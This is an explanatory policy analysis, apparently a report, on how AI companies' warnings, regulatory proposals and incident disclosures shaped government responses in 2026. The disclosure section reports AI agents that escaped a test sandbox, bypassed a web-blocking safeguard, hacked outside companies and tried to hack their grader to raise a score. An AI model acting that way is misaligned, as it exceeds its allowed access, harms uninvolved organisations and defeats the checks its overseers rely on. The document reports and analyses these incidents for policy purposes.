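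2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Companies would need evaluators to tell whether their rivals were keeping to an agreed limit, though evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used it for alignment.

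Two rivals endorsed the essay the same day. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Musk made no commitment for xAI, but Altman's reply is the clearest sign that a warning influenced a competitor. In July OpenAI had said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Less than seven weeks later, its chief executive said pacing was needed now and matched a specific commitment.

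Governments were much less receptive. President Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail, but the same day he denied playing down the danger, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

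Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy and that European governments replied that halting AI was not an option. Amodei had explicitly ruled out a halt. The word "pacing" had helped win over employees and rival executives, but governments still treated the proposal as a plan to halt AI.

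### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies developing frontier models:

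1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
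4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning these measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Two weeks earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had pointed out that the man proposing to pace the race was currently winning it, and had asked whether anyone should let the industry police itself.

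Little of Amodei's plan survived in the accord:

| Amodei's proposal | What the four layers contain |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with continuing, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator, with no such access specified |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |
| Governments require competitors to admit evaluators | A voluntary promise by six companies |

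Even the accord's existing controls may not have changed much inside the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of them, and that such guardrails can fail, as when the model that breached Hugging Face bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products that would let AI work for longer with less supervision.

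### What caused the accord

The signing came 17 days after Amodei's essay. Three of the signatories had also recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and those incidents could explain the timing as well as the essay could. The accord's contents are better evidence of what prompted it than its timing is.

The warnings were about speed, but the accord has no provision on it, which suggests that they were not the main cause. The accord does have a clause about models hacking systems in unintended ways, which Mascellino connects to the disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Basu likewise describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The external evaluator resembles Amodei's first step, but the idea was not his alone, as Illinois had already passed a law that will require independent audits.

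The incidents helped cause the warnings, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons, and his essay in turn gave officials a way to interpret it. Nobody had been hurt, and an official could easily have attributed the attack to carelessness at one company. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if it had happened to them, and Anthropic had reported similar, less severe cases of its own. An incident may need someone credible to explain it before it changes policy.

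The warnings may also have had an unintended effect on the White House. According to Basu, Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. The public argument over pacing may have given him a reason to want a show of unity, which the companies supplied by signing a document that did not limit their speed. This is an inference from how he presented the accord, and no official has confirmed it.

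The events of 2023 offer a rough comparison. Warnings that year preceded voluntary promises at the White House and then a binding duty to report, even though no incident like the one at Hugging Face backed them up. In 2026 there were more specific warnings, from people closer to the technology, and real attacks by AI agents, but the accord that followed was only voluntary. This is probably mainly because Biden and Trump hold very different views of regulation. A warning's effect seems to depend heavily on who receives it, which a company can't choose.

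The incidents therefore best explain the accord's terms, though the warnings probably added to the pressure for some response. Neither produced a rule that binds competitors, and the accord does not require anyone to slow down.

### Whether warnings change minds

Signature totals are poor evidence that a warning persuaded anyone. The people who signed in July worked in the industry and mostly knew the arguments already. The state legislators who issued the September statement had already sponsored AI safety laws. Bores and colleagues adopted the employees' phrase "pace the frontier", but they attributed the urgency to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

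Polls from before and after a warning are not much better evidence of its effect. In the ten days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced an AI proof of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Pachocki also published his essay, and Coxon resigned. A rise in support for regulation between August and late September could have come from any of these events.

An experiment can measure whether a company's warning changes support for regulation. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read the warning or not, then ask everyone about regulation. A third group would read the same text under an independent scientist's name, to test whether the source matters. If half the public already supports a rule, each group needs about 4,400 people to give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 3 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people split into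 two groups would often miss an effect smaller than 9 points, so finding no effect in a poll that size would be only weak evidence that the warning had none.

Public support also does not guarantee legislation. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. A warning also does not address the objection about China, so a company that wants a slowdown has to offer officials both evidence that AI is dangerous and a rule that deals with China.

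## Requests for regulation

A request for regulation, unlike a warning, includes a specific rule, so anyone can check which companies it would bind and whether it would slow them down. Most of the rules AI companies have requested since 2023 would not have slowed any company much, even if governments had adopted them in full.

### Altman's licensing proposal

One early request could have slowed the whole industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit compliance. OpenAI and its rivals would all have needed a licence to train models above that level, so the effect on speed would have depended on how readily the agency granted licences.

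Congress never created the agency, although the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing body that September. Altman later changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By then, President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. A company that asks for a law can withdraw its support at any point before the vote, and a law can take years to pass.

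OpenAI had also opposed a state bill that included independent audits, which Altman had proposed. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He wanted the federal government to set the rules instead. This was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing, so in practice the alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

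### From disclosure to blocked releases

Anthropic's public requests have become stricter over time. In July 2024 it asked California to greatly narrow the power SB 1047 would give the state to act before a model had caused harm. A month later, after the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, the milder disclosure law that followed SB 1047's veto.

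In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These state laws are the main binding results of any AI company's requests so far, although Anthropic's influence on them is hard to measure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, when the text was nearly final. Its support may have made the bill easier to sign, because Newsom could point to a leading developer that accepted it.

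In the essay, which he published on 10 June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had previously asked for little more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have forced companies to spend most of their effort on requirements that mattered little, while missing the biggest risks. He said this had already happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, which the company could at least rewrite. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks.

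His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The framework that Anthropic released with the essay had three main parts:

- A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
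- The government could block or deter a model's deployment if the tests revealed unacceptable risks of those kinds. The law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- Companies would have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue. Such fines would be more likely than California's maximum of $1 million to change the choice in the payoff table.

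Even so, the request was for testing, and a developer whose model was blocked could have kept training the next one. Amodei said that governments might need more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not want to ask for them yet.

Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used an existing power against Anthropic alone, whereas Amodei had asked for a new power that would cover every developer, with limits and safeguards.

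### The five principles of November 2026

By September, Amodei had concluded that capabilities themselves were improving too fast. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined legislation based on that conclusion. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most of the details below come from Parekh's summary and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

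| Principle | What the law would require | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Transparency |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, with power to block a release or an internal training run | Testing |
| Embedded evaluators | A duty on every covered company to admit them | Testing |
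| Speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one | Slowdown |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Slowdown |

Officials could use the testing rule to stop an individual training run, which they could not have done under the June framework. The rule would cause an industry-wide slowdown only if officials stopped many runs. The speed limit would apply to every covered developer, regardless of its test results.

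Amodei considered two ways for the government to apply the pacing principle: limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is open to both but prefers blocking, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. A new law could let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted.

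A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike, though better training methods would gradually weaken it. Capability thresholds would slow only the companies whose safety work had fallen behind. If safety research kept up everywhere, the thresholds would slow no company, as Amodei intends.

Thresholds would also be harder to administer. Nobody can fully test a model before it exists, so an agency that wanted to block training would have to rely on forecasts or on tests during the run. It would also need to measure whether safety had improved enough, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable. So much would depend on officials' judgment that a change of president could make a strict law almost meaningless.

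Parekh says the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei was therefore asking for something like the regime that Altman had proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published one calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Their essay was closer to a warning than a request, because it included no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

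Amodei did answer the objection about China. He wants tighter export controls alongside the domestic rules, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

### How much a waiting period would slow

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, but that Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. Safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the period. The difference fits the prisoner's dilemma, since Anthropic is waiting alone, whereas a law would make its rivals wait too.

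A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the old one. Suppose the new model would make their research 50 percent faster. They would do as much in 90 days with the old model as in 60 days with the new one, so they would lose 30 days. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by *g*, a wait of *w* days delays its successor by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days, as long as the wait ends before the successor is finished.

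| Gain in research speed from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule would therefore have more effect as AI did more of the research. It would also cap the speed of a runaway process. If each model has to wait before it can help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

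Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, an assumption he calls optimistic. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 12 weeks, which is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. His objection is much weaker against the law Amodei wants, under which six waits could add between 12 and 18 months, about as much as the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

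The law would also need careful definitions. A developer might improve its model through many small updates without any one version counting as "significantly more capable". Research on making a model follow instructions reliably can improve both safety and capability, so a company could label it as whichever the rule allowed. Embedded evaluators could notice this more easily than an agency that saw only written reports.

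### The leaked draft bill

Six weeks before the November essay, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a much weaker proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential draft, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

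Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws.

The requirement that a risk be imminent would have restricted the government more than the casualty figure would. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might easily endanger more than 50 people, but a court might not call the danger imminent until someone was trying to use the model for that purpose. In September Amodei had worried about AI swarms that might be six to twelve months away, and a power limited to imminent risks is poorly suited to preventing them. Officials also could not have used the power to limit the overall speed of progress, because that danger does not come from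 any single model.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He adds that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That could happen because courts allow a president the least freedom when he acts against the expressed will of Congress. A company facing an order under an older, vaguer statute could argue that Congress had now specified when the government may block a model, and that its model didn't meet the test. A clause preserving the government's other powers would weaken that argument.

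An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By 20 October the company had promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out "if or how" to turn Amodei's newer ideas on pacing into policy language.

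In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company need not start by proposing its ideal law, but objects to Anthropic offering its draft bill as a template. Lawmakers who expect the most safety-minded developer to ask for more than its rivals may treat its draft as the upper limit of what is reasonable and bargain down from there.

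In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that its language on overriding state laws was too broad. He had not read the document. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join its state and federal lobbying in the coming months.

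This explanation is plausible, but congressional staff write laws from legislative text, so for several weeks Anthropic's chief executive had not read the document most likely to influence a federal law. The document also conflicted with what he wrote in November, when he opposed broad pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

### Trading state laws for a weak federal one

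A company that asks for a federal law can end up with weaker rules than if it had asked for nothing. This can happen if the law is a ceiling, which overrides stricter state standards, rather than a floor, which leaves developers bound by whichever standard is stricter. No large developer can ignore California, so its rules already work much like national ones, and a federal ceiling below them would be deregulation.

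If Congress passed a law in 2027 that required only disclosure and barred states from regulating frontier developers, Illinois would lose the independent audits due to begin in January 2028. Amodei intends his five principles for state and foreign laws as well as federal ones, but states could no longer adopt stricter rules such as a waiting period.

A draft bill that two House members, one from each party, released in June 2026 proposed a similar exchange. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That same month, Amodei wrote that another year or two of present trends would probably lead to AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is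 right, a three-year bar would keep states from acting during the period that matters most.

OpenAI proposed an even more one-sided exchange in March 2025, when it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Later that year, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for up to ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules. Amodei publicly opposed the provision, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

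Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a single federal law should replace state AI rules because a patchwork of different requirements is costly and confusing. His paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, responds to an AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. Someone who wants a slowdown could gain by giving up state disclosure laws in exchange for an enforceable federal limit on how fast companies train their models, since no state law yet sets one. Giving them up for federal disclosure rules would bring a slowdown no closer and would rule out stricter state laws.

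In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas". These two qualifications leave Anthropic room to accept some limits on the states. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the proposal as part of a continuing fight in Washington over pre-emption. Amodei also insisted that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Without that condition, a weak federal law could reduce the pressure that courts already put on developers, even if it left every state law in place.

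### Prospects in Congress

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act and other unfinished bills will lapse unless members reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November. Parekh reports that they are preparing a comprehensive AI bill in the Senate and that some senators want a special AI committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

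President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will hold far fewer seats than that, so they would need many Republicans to vote against their own president. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only once, on the annual defence bill.

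The threat of a veto also affects which bills Congress tries to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance to agree on light regulation that the administration could accept. But Trump has already signed an order to curtail state AI laws, and he may well ask for pre-emption of state laws in exchange for signing a bill. The most likely compromise would then combine modest federal duties with limits on the states.

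A developer that wants its rivals slowed would be better off with a veto of a strong bill than with this compromise. The veto would leave state laws in force and let states add to them, while the compromise could restrict the states long after Trump leaves office in January 2029. The developer therefore has reason to oppose a weak federal bill even when the bill contains some of what it asked for. Meanwhile, it could ask California or New York for a waiting period, which wouldn't need the president's signature and would apply to every large American developer if it survived the companies' lawsuits.

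## Disclosure of dangerous capabilities and incidents

A developer can also show officials what its models have done. Such evidence requires less trust than a warning, because officials can test some of it themselves.

How much they can test depends on the finding. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two new attacks from July 2026, neither of which affects systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other targets a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof would help, but experts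 would still have to check that it proved the right theorem.

Even perfect evidence about a current model supports only part of the case for slowing the industry. Officials can confirm that AI agents attacked a company, but Amodei's fear of a far more capable swarm of agents is a forecast that they cannot confirm in the same way.

An official who accepts the evidence still has to choose a remedy. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months away and advised companies to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw a reason to welcome the dangerous skill, writing that this "could not be a better time for AI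 to get good at cryptanalysis" (codebreaking). The internet is now replacing its old encryption, and attacks that researchers find today help them choose sound replacements.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to approved organisations and privately briefed senior US officials, but doesn't say whether the briefings came before the announcement.

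Four weeks later, on 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made similar agreements in 2024, renegotiated theirs. CAISI can test versions with weakened safeguards, which show what a model could do if its protections failed. JBizNews names Mythos as the immediate catalyst, and the timing fits. But the government already had a testing programme under the 2024 agreements, and the disclosure helped to extend it.

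President Trump issued his executive order on voluntary testing on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. It gave officials until 1 August to write the evaluation framework, which would define which models were eligible for review. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met in Washington to go through a draft, Forlini reported. When the White House kept the text private, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also matters to a developer that wants its rivals slowed, because outsiders can't tell whether a rival has met the terms without reading them.

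No other disclosure in 2026 involved so many of a company's competitors, but none of them had to take part, and Congress has given CAISI no permanent legal authority. CAISI can also do only limited checks on what it is told. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told JBizNews that it has fewer staff, less computing power and less specialised talent than the companies whose models it tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

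OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had instructed them to do this. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI paused its model training afterwards. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into outside organisations three times during testing.

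Unlike the Mythos disclosure, this one described an incident as well as a capability. Officials could ask the victims what had happened, and they didn't have to imagine how a criminal might misuse the model, because it had caused the incident without a criminal's involvement.

The US government nevertheless reacted more slowly. The meeting about the evaluation framework took place two weeks after the disclosure, but the June order had already set its timing. The clearest American response came ten weeks after the disclosure, when six companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a clause about models hacking systems in unintended ways. In October, the European Commission sent questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the Accord nor the Commission's questions put competitors under a new legal duty.

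The companies first used the incident to argue for better defences. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A day earlier OpenAI had admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. But another two weeks passed before Amodei made the incident central to an argument for slower progress.

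### Weaknesses in encryption

In the third case, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Before telling the public, the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to US officials and consulted them on what to reveal and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026).

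By then the government had already responded publicly. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to move immediately to post-quantum encryption. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers and also avoid the weaknesses the two companies had found. The NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

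Both messages can be true, although they seemed to conflict. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's release, in which the agency explains that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. Information that has to stay secret for ten years therefore needs new encryption well before anyone can break the old kind.

The people who use encryption bore the burden. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods. Operators of national security systems also face a 1 January deadline under the agency's standard, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI promised to move their own systems by mid-2027 and to strengthen the safeguards on their models. No government has limited the development of models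 that can find such weaknesses, though the public learned of the discovery only a few days ago.

Outsiders cannot judge how fast the government acted, because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries. President Trump had also signed an order in June, before the announcement, to speed up the change to post-quantum encryption, so the disclosure gave officials a reason to accelerate work they were already doing.

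Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is useful corroboration, although it came from a close US ally that had received the information from Washington. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030 to switch, so the two governments reached different conclusions from the same warning about how much faster to move.

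Telling only governments about a dangerous capability protects the public from attackers, but it also prevents the public from checking the claims. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that officials named no algorithms and that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. He fears that organisations will rush the upgrade and break important systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published an unrelated and impractical attack on post-quantum encryption two days before the NSA's announcement.

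Secrecy also works against a company that wants an industry-wide slowdown. Voters and legislators can't use evidence they haven't seen to argue for a rule, so the agency that has seen it chooses the remedy. An agency responsible for encryption will naturally recommend better encryption rather than a slowdown.

### Whether governments respond to the hazard or the pace

| Hazard disclosed | Main response | Who was expected to act |
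|---|---|---|
| A model that finds and exploits software flaws | Testing before release | Developers that agree to take part |
| Agents that attack outsiders during a test | The Accord; questions from Europe | Six signatories; OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Weaknesses in encryption | A faster move to new encryption | Mainly operators of sensitive networks |

In each case, governments addressed the particular hazard without trying to slow AI development. One explanation is that they did roughly what the companies asked. In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the move to new encryption and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That case is therefore little evidence of how officials would respond to a disclosure that came with a request to slow down.

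A better test came on 4 June, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Axios reports that Anthropic also became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. This time the hazard was the pace of AI development, and the company had proposed a remedy. Eight days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control letter, which did nothing to slow training there or anywhere else. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the next would fail, but this one is stronger evidence than the encryption case.

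OpenAI followed the same pattern. On 1 September it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability but that it would still release the model broadly soon, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Only trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber features at first. Restricting those features deals with the hazard while OpenAI sells the rest of the model.

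Officials have practical reasons to behave this way. Some agency is already responsible for fixing a software flaw or a weak cipher, with a budget and a list of tasks, and its officials can tell when they have finished. No American agency is responsible for the speed of AI development. The same disclosure can also strengthen the case for developing AI quickly. The NSA and its partners called American leadership in AI "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure" in the same statement that announced the weaknesses.

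Fixing hazards one at a time can be a reasonable policy if the repairs are quick enough. Suppose AI uncovers one weakness a year as serious as the one in encryption, and each takes four years to repair. About four will then be unrepaired at any time, because the average number equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by the repair time. If AI progress doubles in speed and weaknesses appear twice as often, about eight will be unrepaired. Halving the pace of AI progress would bring the number back to four, but so would cutting the repair time to two years.

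Disclosing one hazard rarely makes the case for a slowdown, because officials can always try to fix it faster, possibly with AI's help. A developer would have to show that hazards are appearing faster than anyone can fix them, or that some can't be fixed afterwards, such as a model permanently escaping its developer's control. A list of known weaknesses, showing how long each took to fix or has remained unfixed, would support the first claim better than another striking demonstration.

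### The bird flu experiments

Disclosure slowed research in one well-known case from biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. The board dropped its objection to revised versions of the papers, and the journals published them in 2012.

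In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017. The government imposed it almost three years after the earlier moratorium began, and soon after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, so the original disclosure was only one of its causes.

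These pauses still fit the pattern in one respect, because they covered a narrow set of experiments while the rest of virology continued. But the research itself was the hazard, so stopping it was the obvious response. When a general-purpose AI model is good at hacking, officials can restrict its use for hacking without withdrawing the model.

Funding and the size of the field also mattered. The US government funded much of the flu research, including some abroad, and could withdraw that funding without a new law, whereas frontier AI developers rely on investors and customers. The flu field was also small enough for 39 scientists to speak for most of it, and its members had little revenue to lose by pausing. If AI companies paused, a single company that kept going could take its rivals' customers.

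The closest equivalent in AI would be a pause on one kind of work, such as using new models to improve their successors. A developer could make the case for such a pause by disclosing evidence that the work is itself dangerous. Officials could then stop that work without having to stop AI progress as a whole.

### What disclosure costs the company

A company that admits an incident gives regulators evidence to use against it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The Commission's AI Office had asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, reports that the office did so after finding the documents they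 had volunteered insufficient.

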